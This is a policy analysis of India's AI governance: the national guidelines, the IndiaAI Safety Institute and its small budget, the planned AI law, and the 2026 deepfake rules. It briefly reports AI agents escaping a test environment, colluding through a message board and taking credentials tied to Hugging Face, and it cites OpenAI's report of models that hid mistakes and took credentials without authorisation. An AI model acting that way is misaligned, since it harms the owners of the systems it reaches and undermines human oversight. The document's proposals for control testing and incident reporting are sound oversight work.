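Deepfakes and AI agents that escape their limits need different remedies. If a man asks an app for a fake sexual video of a colleague and gets one, the app has done what he wanted. The harm lies in his use of it, so a better test environment for AI would not have helped the colleague. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the AI systems themselves caused the trouble, and labels on synthetic video would not have stopped them. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reports that AI agents got out of their isolated test environment, worked together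 through an external message board and accessed credentials linked to Hugging Face.

The committee's phrase "safety controls" covers both meanings. Officials have also begun to talk about controlling AI systems. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, cited the Hugging Face attack when arguing for proper regulation and guardrails.

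Existing policy mostly addresses harmful uses of AI, as in the IT Rules on synthetic content and most of the committee's March 2026 report. The main policy document, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), covers both meanings of AI safety, though unevenly. A group that MeitY appointed under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras drafted the guidelines, which list six kinds of risk: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic disruption, threats to national security, and loss of control.

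On loss of control, the drafters warn that advanced systems could coordinate covertly. They recommend human review at critical decision points, and automatic "circuit breakers" where a system acts too fast for people to supervise, as in algorithmic trading. They also want audit trails and regular testing, especially in critical sectors. Most of this advice is for organisations that run AI systems. The drafters say much less about how developers should check, before release, whether a model will stay within its limits.

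### The AI Governance Guidelines

The guidelines start from seven principles, or *sutras*, adapted from a report for India's central bank. Six call for trust, human oversight, fair treatment, clear responsibility, systems that users can understand, and systems that are safe, robust and environmentally sustainable. The seventh, "innovation over restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution when other things are equal. The guidelines do not explain how serious a risk must be for caution to come first, so the principle gives regulators little help with hard cases.

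On legislation, the drafters took the position that MeitY later put to the committee. They wrote that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks" and that regulators should apply existing law in their own sectors. (MeitY has since promised a consultation paper, which is late, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).)

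The drafters did find gaps, however. Safe harbour probably does not protect many AI systems that generate or modify content, because section 79 of the IT Act covers services that pass on other people's content without changing it. They also want a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, since someone could learn a foetus's sex by misusing an AI model that reads medical scans.

Under the proposed structure, an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and assess risks. Sector regulators would keep the power to enforce the law.

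The drafters rely mainly on voluntary codes, technical standards and self-certification for companies. They suggest rewards such as government endorsement and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try out new products with some legal immunity. They also expect outside pressure to help, including hearings where parliamentary bodies question firms about voluntary compliance. The committee could therefore apply some of this pressure without a new law. It could start by asking MeitY about the compliance schedule that the drafters suggested for the following 9 to 12 months, which ended in November 2026.

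Thirteen companies joined the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Roy and Kushe, 2026, *India's AI Ecosystem*). The commitments add little to India's AI safety measures because they do not require safety tests.

The proposed national database of AI incidents is more promising. Regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and a central system would draw on them. Organisations could report incidents confidentially and without the threat of penalties, so that others could learn from their mistakes.

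The main text and the glossary define an incident differently. The main text uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which an AI system must have led to a specific harm. The glossary requires only a malfunction or unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. Suppose an AI agent at an Indian bank gives itself permission to move customers' money, and an employee stops it in time. The bank has an incident to report under the glossary definition but not under the OECD's, so if the OECD's applies, other banks that use the same agent may never hear of the problem. The action plan puts the launch of the database in the "medium term" and gives no date.

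### What is binding

The table shows how the law firm AZB & Partners classified the main instruments in its *India AI Regulatory Tracker* on 1 July 2026.

| Instrument | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Principles, voluntary measures, new bodies | Advisory |
| Securities regulations, February 2025 | Responsibility for AI that financial firms use | In force |
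| IT Rules amendment, February 2026 | Synthetic content | In force |
| Competition regulator's note, March 2026 | Self-audits of AI tools | Advisory |
| CERT-In blueprint, May 2026 | Defence against AI-assisted attacks | Advisory |
| Second IT Rules amendment, March and April 2026 | Platforms' compliance with MeitY's advisories and guidelines | Draft |

The securities regulations make stock exchanges, depositories and other regulated firms liable to investors for the consequences of any AI output the firms rely on, whether they built the tool or bought it.

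The draft amendment could give MeitY's advice much more force, because a platform that ignored the ministry's written advisories, codes or guidelines would risk losing its safe harbour. MeitY could then reissue parts of the voluntary framework with a stated legal basis. The change would not apply to developers that do not count as intermediaries.

ANI's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, made this claim to the Rajya Sabha in December 2025. The claim overstates the guidelines' force, because they are advisory. They also leave open which systems are high-risk, because they only recommend creating an Indian system for classifying risks.

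Ashish Tulsankar, an AI entrepreneur in Mumbai, expects "uneven results" from the guidelines. In an interview for The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead*, he predicted that serious companies would use them as a design specification, but that many smaller ones, lacking staff or money, would not do so until forced. This seems right, and it is a problem for a framework that relies on voluntary compliance.

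The drafters record more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier draft, so The Federal is too harsh when it also criticises a lack of public consultation. Its point about existing law is stronger, because the guidelines depend on the data protection law and the IT Rules. Opponents have challenged both in the Supreme Court, partly over fears of government surveillance and the suppression of dissent.

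### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Officials have described the institute's status inconsistently. In his November 2025 foreword to the guidelines, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, wrote that the IndiaAI Mission had already "instituted" it. In February 2026, the government's Press Information Bureau (2026) listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommended establishing. In October, Shrivastava said that the mission would add projects after the institute's "formal constitution". Most likely, the government had launched the institute as a programme but had not yet set it up as an organisation by early October.

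Under the "hub-and-spoke" design, a central secretariat would handle research, drafting and training, while universities, companies and other partners would do much of the technical work. This is a cheap way to use India's existing expertise. It is less suitable for testing a new model in the days before its release, because that requires a permanent team that can start at once and keep a company's secrets.

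The institute is supposed to advise, and would have no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release. That may reassure some early critics. A 2024 essay from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a fear in Indian industry that a safety institute would become one more bureaucracy.

So far, the work consists of research projects. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser reports that the mission selected eight projects in the first round. According to an annexure from the Press Information Bureau, IIT Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without ruining its general performance. This could help, for example, a developer who finds private medical records in the training data. IIT Roorkee is developing synthetic data and training methods to reduce bias.

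In October 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced that the second round had drawn more than 400 proposals and produced five projects. They cover deepfake detection, bias audits and penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. One of the deepfake projects, Saakshya, is a joint effort by IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras. The guidelines propose that an expert group develop global standards for watermarks, which mark content as AI-made, but acknowledge that malicious users can get around such tools.

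The eight and five projects total 13, the same number Shrivastava gave a year later, so the mission seems to have added none between October 2025 and October 2026. AI agents became much more capable during that year. The projects described here could reduce real harms, but none studies whether a capable agent stays within its instructions.

The government does not seem to have published the institute's staff numbers. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the conference where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", a standard set of tests for comparing models. His criticism has some credibility because his university has at least two of the 13 projects.

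India has also had trouble getting access to the most advanced models. In July 2026 it was still negotiating with the United States to join Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). India wanted to use the company's model to look for weaknesses in its critical digital infrastructure. Checking the model's own safety would need a separate arrangement.

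*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warns that if India waits, other countries will define what AI safety means for the developing world.

### The safety budget

The IndiaAI Mission allocates about 0.2% of its five-year budget to "Safe and Trusted AI", the line that pays for the projects. That is ₹20.46 crore out of ₹10,371.92 crore, according to the March 2026 report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Computing gets 223 times as much, and overheads and contingency get five times as much. The government does not seem to have announced a revision.

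Spread over five years, ₹20.46 crore is about ₹4.1 crore a year. That would pay 20 researchers ₹20 lakh each, leaving almost nothing for equipment or the 13 projects.

By comparison, Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. That was about ₹1,000 crore at the time, roughly 50 times India's allocation. *AI Safety Institute Landscape* gives the same British figure and puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million, more than four times India's five-year allocation, but it is an unsigned online overview and so a weak source.

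The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because salaries are lower in India and the institute could use computing that the mission pays for under another heading. But neither comes close to explaining a factor of 50. The present budget can support useful university research, but not a team that tests each important model as it comes out.

### What could the review ask of developers?

In July 2026, Krishnan said India needed "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). "Must" goes further than the guidelines' voluntary approach. The committee could help by working out what such duties would involve.

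Testing before release would be the most demanding option. To check for misuse, a tester might send an image app 1,000 requests in several Indian languages for sexual pictures of real people, and count how many it fulfils. To check whether an AI agent stays under control, a tester might give it a routine task on an isolated network, leave an administrator's password within reach, and count how often the agent uses it without permission. The committee would also have to consider who should run the tests, what result is acceptable and whether anyone could stop a release.

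India briefly tried a stricter approach in 2024. On 1 March, MeitY issued an advisory telling companies to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. After industry objected, MeitY replaced it two weeks later with one that AZB & Partners summarise as advice on bias, labels and warnings about unreliable output. The guidelines also discourage mandatory approvals unless a regulator considers them necessary. Requiring companies to test their models and publish the results would be easier to defend than requiring a licence, because officials would not have to approve every model.

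Incident reporting would burden companies less. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six cases of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026, including models that concealed mistakes and acquired credentials without authorisation. But the more embarrassing an incident is, the more reason a company has to withhold it. The committee could recommend compulsory reports of serious incidents, including near misses, and keep the drafters' promise not to penalise companies that report promptly.

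The committee could also ask for outside evaluators to be given more access to AI models. Anyone with an ordinary account can test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in Tamil, but evaluators need more than that to examine a model before its launch, switch off the filters around it or read the developer's internal test results. Members could ask each large AI company whether it gives such access to the British or American institute and whether it would do the same for India's, so that even a refusal would be on the record.

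### Should India regulate models or their uses?

The usual reply to such proposals is that India mostly deploys other countries' models and should regulate how people use them. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) reports that India built only two of the 257 AI models on sale worldwide and uses American and Chinese models for almost all of its AI work. The guidelines also favour regulating applications and leaving the underlying technology alone.

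Chetan Mangalwedhe, the founder of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard in September 2026 that rules for models should stay voluntary, but that rules for uses such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services should be binding. Mangalwedhe argued that a broad AI law would burden start-ups that only build on foreign models. This position should change if an Indian lab trains a frontier model, or if a system in use in India causes widespread harm.

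Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told the newspaper that India needs an independent regulator for high-risk and frontier AI. The regulator could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases, while lower-risk uses would stay under voluntary standards. Padmanabhuni works in AI testing and so has a commercial interest in compulsory tests. But the argument for testing foreign models in India is sound, because a developer abroad may not check how its model handles regional accents, caste or religion.

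Mangalwedhe is largely right about harmful uses. Indian regulators can easily act against an Indian bank or employer. Securities rules, for example, already make a broker who relies on a bad answer from an American model liable to the investor, which gives the broker good reason to test the model or demand evidence from its maker.

The case is weaker for the control of AI systems. A bank can check whether an agent treats loan applicants fairly, but it can't easily find out whether the agent would bypass security limits in a rare situation. The Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) treats frontier AI as an operational and geopolitical risk for such institutions and calls for India to build stronger evaluation and oversight.

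Rules for users of AI also don't protect outsiders harmed by systems they didn't deploy. Hugging Face had not deployed the agents that attacked it, and the same could happen to an Indian company. Indian rules for developers might not help that company much either if the laboratory that developed the agents is abroad. Early warning from other governments might help more. China and the United States agreed in late September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents, and Shrivastava has argued that India and other countries should take part in the talks that shape the rules.

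India is also starting to develop its own AI models. On 4 November 2026, the IndiaAI Mission released two Indian foundation models, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other companies can build on. The mission has offered to cover up to 25% of computing costs for start-ups that develop such models, partly as grants and partly in return for shares. It could require safety tests and incident reports from start-ups that take the money, without a new law.

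## Is the government preparing an AI law?

Yes, according to Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, but the government has not published a bill or the consultation paper that is supposed to come first. Vaishnaw promised the paper by early November 2026. Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that it was delayed and that his ministry had cited developments in advanced AI models.

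### From "no law" to "not yet"

In April 2023, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha in writing that the government was not considering an AI law or planning to regulate the technology's growth. He acknowledged that AI carried risks, including bias, loss of privacy and uncertainty over who is responsible for harm, according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth*.

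Parts of the government already wanted something firmer. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) point out in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* that, at about the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned "regulation of high-risk AI systems". They interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and found the government divided. MeitY favoured a light touch, while another official who worked on AI policy thought the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks.

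That division may explain the advisory of 1 March 2024, in which MeitY told companies to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the idea had come from another agency. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the advisory's quick withdrawal as a sign of agility, though a company planning a launch in those two weeks might have disagreed. The advisory's legal force was also doubtful. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that such advisories are not binding rules under Indian law.

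By the end of 2024, the government's answer was less definite. A member of the Rajya Sabha asked whether it planned an AI law. In his written reply, printed in the Rajya Sabha's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw listed the IT Rules, the data protection law and an advisory group working on an Indian framework, but did not answer yes or no. Later that month he told the Lok Sabha that the government was "open to the idea" of a law but that it would need a "lot of consensus", according to NDTV's *Government Open To New Law On AI Regulation*.

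The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 moved the government back towards existing law. S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, explained in December that India already had many laws, and that those on data protection and intellectual property covered a fair number of AI issues. He would avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). Three days later, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a *horizontal* AI law (one that applies across all sectors) "at this stage", according to a Press Information Bureau release.

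Krishnan's position was still much the same on 20 January 2026. He ruled out an AI law in the next session of Parliament but said India might need one in future, according to a press report that LexisNexis (2026) reposted.

### What changed in mid-2026

The first clear sign of a change came on 11 June 2026, when Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that India needed a new law specific to AI. He said that the IT Act dated from 2000 and that the world of AI was very different. In the column *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, privacy executive Nadkarni (2026) suggests that the government might instead put the AI provisions into its long-planned revision of the IT Act.

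Krishnan then said at an industry event on cybersecurity on 3 July that MeitY had used the IT Rules and other existing provisions, but "now probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he would not give a timetable, because officials can only prepare a draft. On 9 July, he said that the ministry would start talks with interested groups and begin drafting, according to Nadkarni's August column.

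In January the ministry's top official considered existing law adequate, but less than six months later he did not. Neither man fully explained why. Krishnan told an interviewer in July that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models, IANS reported. India's central bank had also become worried about frontier models, and in early June it gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the models' cyber risks. Concern about the most capable models therefore probably contributed to the change of view, alongside older worries about fraud and deepfakes.

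On 30 March, ten weeks before Vaishnaw's interview, the committee had asked the government to explore a law. There is no clear sign that its report caused the change, though the committee could claim some credit based on the timing. Its request was brief and mild, and the government had other reasons to act.

### The promised paper

A consultation paper describes a problem and possible solutions so that the public can comment on them. It has no legal force and does not have to include a draft law.

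Vaishnaw promised this paper on 8 October 2026, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI. *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as saying he would "request the department" to produce it. This suggests MeitY had not finished the paper and may hardly have started, so a month was ambitious.

He put safety first and described deepfakes as a major focus, since people increasingly cannot tell them from genuine recordings. The other themes were harm to users, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills, and making sure AI leaves no section of society behind. These would be difficult to fit into one law, because a statute can fairly easily require developers to test a model, but retraining workers depends mostly on money and teachers.

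Vaishnaw also said that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). He did not say whether he meant that companies would write their own standards or that they would do most of the work of complying with the government's. This may be the most important question about the plan for a company that develops AI models.

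On 8 October he spoke of "regulations", which could have meant more amendments to the IT Rules. On 23 October he told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law as well as additional regulation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* reports that he wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses, and called for the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He named several industries that were adopting AI quickly, including banking and insurance, but did not specify any duties for them. He gave no publication date, although his original deadline was two weeks away.

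The paper was about four weeks late when the December report came out. Hindustan Times linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption, which scrambles data to protect bank payments and private messages.

MeitY's reason for the delay is plausible. If officials planned the paper mainly around deepfakes and harm to users, and then became worried that AI could weaken encryption, publishing the old version would have invited comments on only part of the problem. But advanced models will keep developing, so the same reason would justify another delay next month or next year. Consultation is also the easiest stage at which to admit uncertainty, because the ministry can ask questions it cannot yet answer and publish a supplement later.

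The delay may also just reflect the government's usual pace on technology policy, since four weeks is short compared with two other waits. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the second paper did not yet exist. The Digital India Act has been under discussion since 2023, and there is still no bill.

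### What the government can do without a law

Meanwhile, the government is using other powers. Vaishnaw said in October that it would draw up a list of approved companies and let only those bid for AI projects in central and state government departments. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may also ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Neither step requires an AI Act, since a government can set conditions for what it buys.

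MeitY is also trying to strengthen its advisories through the draft IT Rules amendment, which would tie safe harbour to compliance with them. The ministry accepted comments on the draft until 7 May 2026. AZB & Partners note that each advisory would have to identify the kinds of intermediary it covers. If the amendment had been in force in March 2024, platforms would have found it harder to dismiss that month's permission requirement, though MeitY would first have needed a legal basis for it.

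Existing law may already give the government some power over product launches, as a dispute over WhatsApp shows. When the company announced optional usernames in June 2026, MeitY feared that criminals would use them for impersonation. It asked WhatsApp to hold back the feature in India during a consultation, and cited section 79 of the IT Act, the safe harbour provision. Nadkarni reports that this led people to ask whether safe harbour was becoming a system for approving products before launch. An AI law could limit this discretion by stating when the ministry may delay a product and how a company can appeal.

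### What does "techno-legal" mean?

Vaishnaw says that law alone cannot regulate AI and that India needs a "techno-legal" approach, in which the law sets a duty and a technical system helps enforce it. He has contrasted this with the approach of countries that believe a law will ensure safety, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. As examples, the government usually cites the deepfake-detection and privacy tools it pays universities to develop.

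Suppose a start-up wants to train a model to find tuberculosis in a hospital's chest X-rays. A purely legal approach would let the hospital send the images under a contract that forbids copying, and a court could punish the start-up if it broke the contract. A techno-legal approach would keep the images on a secure computer that logs every use. The start-up would send its training program there and take away only the trained model, so it would have much less opportunity to copy the images.

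According to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026), MeitY launched a handbook on 31 October 2026 for sharing AI training data while protecting privacy and intellectual property. The handbook is based on a design called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture.

The approach is sensible where the technology works, but it does not settle what happens when the technology fails. A trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so a patient's details might still leak from the start-up's model. It would then be a legal question whether the hospital, the start-up or the operator of the secure computer should compensate the patient.

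The term "techno-legal" is also a poor guide to how strict the government intends to be. In December 2025, the government used it to describe its approach while arguing that India needed no general AI law. Vaishnaw used the same term in October 2026 to introduce new regulation.

### Does India need a general AI law?

The best survey of Indian opinion on this is still Mohanty and Sahu's. It draws on only 17 interviews, all anonymous and from 2024, so each group in the table may consist of only a few people.

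| Group | View of a general AI law | Main reason | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | None of those interviewed supported one | Strict rules would hold back innovation | Self-regulation, with extra rules for high-risk uses |
| Activists and scholars | Most opposed one for the time being | One law might miss differences between uses | Intervention where AI could cause irreversible harm or violate fundamental rights |
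| Lawyers, first camp | Opposed | Only a narrow range of issues needs new rules | Better use of existing law |
| Lawyers, second camp | In favour | AI may cause unintended harm as its use spreads | A separate AI law |

The companies and the activists reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Activists distrusted industry lobbying for self-regulation, and one scholar called the claim that rules stifle innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. One activist worried most about the government's own use of AI, including facial recognition in public services, and wanted a review of how public bodies buy AI. The list of approved suppliers might help a little if the government checks the suppliers' systems as well as their finances.

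Companies also disagreed with each other. One executive thought that AI presented no new risks and needed no new rules, while Microsoft had called for laws aimed at highly capable foundation models. Microsoft could pay for compliance more easily than a small competitor could, so its support doesn't prove that the burden would be light.

Events since then have strengthened the case for sector rules in finance. In June 2026, within three weeks of asking banks about cyber risks, the central bank published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI systems that banks buy from outside suppliers. No general law could have reached banks that fast. The central bank also knows how a faulty credit model could harm a bank.

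Courts have also used existing law against deepfakes. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) describes a Delhi High Court order protecting the film star Allu Arjun from AI imitations. Courts later helped a member of the Rajya Sabha and a government minister. But most people cannot go to a high court each time someone fakes their image. In the minister's case, the Bombay High Court asked why platforms had no effective process for people who had not sued.

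Sector rules work less well where no strong regulator exists. Nobody supervises farming advice as closely as the central bank supervises lending, and better banking rules would do little for a farmer who loses a crop after following an AI system's advice. General-purpose chatbots are another gap. In the Monsoon Session of 2026, the opposition member Manish Tewari asked whether they count as intermediaries and so qualify for safe harbour. Prasada replied that the answer depends on the service, the AI system's function and the provisions that apply.

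That answer is legally defensible but of little use to someone who has been harmed. For example, a chatbot might give a depressed teenager dangerous advice. If a court decides that the chatbot is an intermediary, the company may be protected as though it had only passed on another person's words. If not, the company loses that protection, but the duties in the IT Rules may not apply to it either. The family could spend years in court before learning which is the case. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, a law firm's guide, similarly notes that the February 2026 rules on synthetic content bind only intermediaries.

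The disagreement is narrower than the phrase "general AI law" suggests. A detailed code for every use of AI would probably be a mistake, for the reasons the scholars gave, and would soon be out of date. A short law could define who is liable when an AI system causes harm, settle the status of chatbots and set basic duties for developers of the most capable models. The central bank and other regulators could then write the detailed rules for their own sectors. Such a law would address the activists' concerns only if it also applied to the police and government departments.

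### How could the committee affect the law?

MeitY's paper will probably appear before the committee reports on AI safety, even if the paper is months late, because an inquiry at the pace of the last one would not produce a report until 2028. The committee could still be useful before then by calling MeitY to a hearing soon after the paper comes out and sending written questions on each proposal, while officials are still deciding what to put in the bill.

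The committee and MeitY risk waiting for each other. The committee might postpone its hearings until it has a paper to discuss, and MeitY might answer the March recommendation by saying that a consultation is coming. The committee could avoid this by asking now whether MeitY plans a separate Act or a replacement for the IT Act, and what work on the paper remains.

The committee could also press for an agreed government position. In April 2026, the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a body of several ministries, to coordinate policy. In the committee's last inquiry, MeitY and the Home Ministry had given conflicting answers on whether existing law was enough. The committee can put the question to both ministries again, under oath if necessary.

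Unlike the committee, the ministry can draft a bill, amend the IT Rules in the meantime and invite public comment. But the committee can offer agreement across parties. Vaishnaw said in 2024 that an AI law would need a lot of consensus, and a report that both government and opposition members support would be good evidence of it.

A government AI bill would reach the committee only if it were referred there, which is far from certain. Of the nine bills the government introduced in the winter session of 2025, two went to committees (PRS Legislative Research, 2025). Parliament could instead create a special joint committee, as it did for the data protection bill of 2019. The IT committee's members, who had spent more than a year on AI, might then have no formal part in examining the bill.

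## What does Indian law now require for deepfakes?

Since 20 February 2026, India's IT Rules have required online services to label realistic synthetic video, images and audio, embed identifying data in the files, and keep the most harmful kinds off their systems. Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or senior official. The limit is two hours when a person complains about an intimate or impersonating image of themselves.

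These duties fall on companies. The amendment does not make creating a deepfake a separate offence, according to JSA's *India's deepfake rules tighten platform liability*. Someone who makes one can still face older charges, such as cheating by impersonation under section 66D of the IT Act, which carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to ₹1 lakh (₹100,000).

MeitY published the final text on 10 February, ten days before it took effect. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), dated 26 February, corrected two passages that cited the code of criminal procedure but left out the criminal code, so earlier summaries may name the wrong law.

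### What counts as synthetic content

SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026) gives the definition of synthetically generated information (SGI) in nearly official wording. SGI is audio, images or video made or altered by computer so that it appears real, and it must show a person or event in a way that people would probably take for the real thing. This includes a cloned voice but not a cartoon of a minister, because nobody would mistake the cartoon for a recording. The definition excludes text, though a fabricated news article may still be unlawful under older rules.

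The exceptions cover three kinds of ordinary work:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, that does not change the meaning
- documents, presentations and teaching materials, unless the result is a false document or record
- changes that only improve accessibility, translation, quality or searchability, without altering a material part of the original

The last exception could be hard to apply to political dubbing. Suppose a party uses AI to turn a candidate's Hindi speech into Tamil, in the candidate's own voice and with matching lip movements. The purpose is translation, but the tool has replaced the voice and altered the face, which probably changes a material part of the recording. If so, the party would need to label the video. This seems fair, since viewers would otherwise assume the candidate speaks Tamil.

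Indian law has no separate exception for satire. A realistic spoof of a minister counts as synthetically generated information (SGI), and whether it is also unlawful depends largely on whether it could deceive people. A clear label helps the spoof's creator, but only until someone crops it out and reposts the clip.

Services that offer tools for making or sharing SGI must block four kinds of it, even with a label:

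- sexual material, including child abuse material, intimate images without consent and obscene content
- false documents and electronic records, such as a forged identity card
- material that helps people make or obtain explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of a real person or event that could deceive people

### What changed after the October 2025 draft

On 22 October 2025, MeitY published a draft for comment, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*. The table compares this draft with the rules now in force.

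| Point | October 2025 draft | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information, including text | Audio, images and video |
| Exceptions | None | Editing, ordinary documents, accessibility and translation |
| Visible label | At least 10% of the picture | Clear and prominent, with no fixed size |
| Audio notice | During the first 10% of the recording | Before the recording |
| Metadata | An alternative to a label | Required as well, where technically feasible |
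| Banned categories | None listed | Four |
| Removal deadlines | No change | Much shorter |

Most changes to the definition and labels made the rules more workable. Under the draft, a three-minute song with a synthetic voice would have needed a notice within its first 18 seconds, and a label would have had to cover a tenth of an AI-made portrait. In *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*, the digital rights group SFLC.in also welcomed the exclusion of text and the good-faith exceptions.

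The deadlines and the banned categories are harder to defend procedurally because nobody could comment on them during the consultation. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes this complaint in *India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026) and asks the government to pause the rules and consult again. CCIA is right about the deadlines, but its argument is weaker when it lists labels among the provisions added after the draft, since the draft had a stricter label requirement. Its objection that nobody can reliably identify AI-written text has little bearing on the SGI duties, which do not cover text.

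### One fake video, step by step

In the earlier example, a rival's supporter uses an AI app two days before the vote to fabricate a video in which a candidate appears to withdraw from the election.

The app should refuse, because the video falsely shows a real person and could deceive voters. Its operator must use "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to prevent such content, which might include a filter for requests that name politicians. It must also remind users at least once every three months that misuse can lead to prosecution.

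If the supporter had asked for something lawful, such as a realistic street scene for an advertisement, the app would have had to add a visible label and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata in the file with a unique identifier or the name of the tool. The operator must not offer users a way to remove the label or the metadata.

The supporter gets around the filter and uploads the video to a *significant social media intermediary*, a platform with more than 50 lakh (5 million) registered users in India. Before publishing it, the platform must ask whether the content is synthetic. The supporter answers no. The platform must then check the answer. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, suggests using metadata and detection software. If the check finds that the video is synthetic, the platform must block it because it is deceptive. The platform would have to label lawful synthetic content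 instead. If the check does not detect that the video is synthetic, the video goes online without a label. Smaller platforms do not have to ask for a declaration.

Once the video is online, the deadline depends on who objects to it and how.

| What happens | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court or authorised official orders the removal of unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| The person shown, or someone acting for them, complains of nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
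| A user asks for the removal of certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A user makes any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

If the candidate complains about the fake video, the platform has two hours to act. If a voter reports it instead, the platform probably has 36 hours, which would leave the video up for most of the time before the election. If the police order its removal, the platform must comply within three hours. That three-hour limit also applies to genuine recordings and written posts.

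After removing the video, the platform can suspend the supporter's account but must preserve the evidence. It must report the matter to the authorities if the law requires such offences to be reported. It may also have to give the supporter's identity to the candidate. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government information portal, adds that disclosure must follow due process and legal requirements. SFLC.in objects that the rules do not prescribe that process. This matters because someone could accuse an anonymous critic of making a deepfake just to learn who the critic is.

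Now suppose the video is genuine. The candidate did withdraw, regretted it, and told the platform that the recording was a deepfake. The platform still has only two hours, and a cautious moderator may well take the video down. The uploader can complain to the platform's grievance officer, who has seven days to decide. The uploader can then appeal to a central government forum, which should try to decide within 30 days, but by then the election is long over.

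### How a platform can lose safe harbour

A large platform fails its duty of care if it knowingly permits or promotes synthetic content that breaks the rules, or fails to act on it. It can then lose safe harbour without MeitY having to revoke a licence or issue a fine. The candidate would sue the platform, the platform would plead safe harbour, and the court would decide whether the platform had met its duties. If the platform lost that argument, the candidate would still have to prove defamation or some other legal wrong.

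A platform's risk when its detector misses a fake depends on the word "knowingly". In its answers, MeitY applies the word to permitting, promoting and failing to act, so a platform should not lose its protection over an honest mistake by a reasonable system. But the rules also make large platforms responsible for ensuring that no synthetic content appears without a declaration or label. That sounds more like a guarantee of success, which no detector can give. SFLC.in fears that platforms will lose protection merely for being aware of a violation, and will monitor and censor too much as a result.

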